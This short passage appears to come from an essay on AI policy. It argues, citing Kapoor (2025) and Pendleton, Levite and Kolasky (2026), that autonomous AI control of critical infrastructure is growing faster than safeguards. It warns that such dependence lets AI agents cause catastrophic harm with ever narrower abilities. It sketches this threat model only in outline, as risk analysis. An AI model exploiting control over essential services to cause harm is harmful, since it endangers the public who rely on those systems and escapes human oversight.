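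One of the most important choices is how much control to give AI over essential services. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and researchers who expect much faster AI progress than he does both oppose autonomous AI control of critical systems. But companies are already becoming more dependent on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. If this continues, agents will need an ever narrower range of abilities to do catastrophic harm, even if the agents themselves stop improving.
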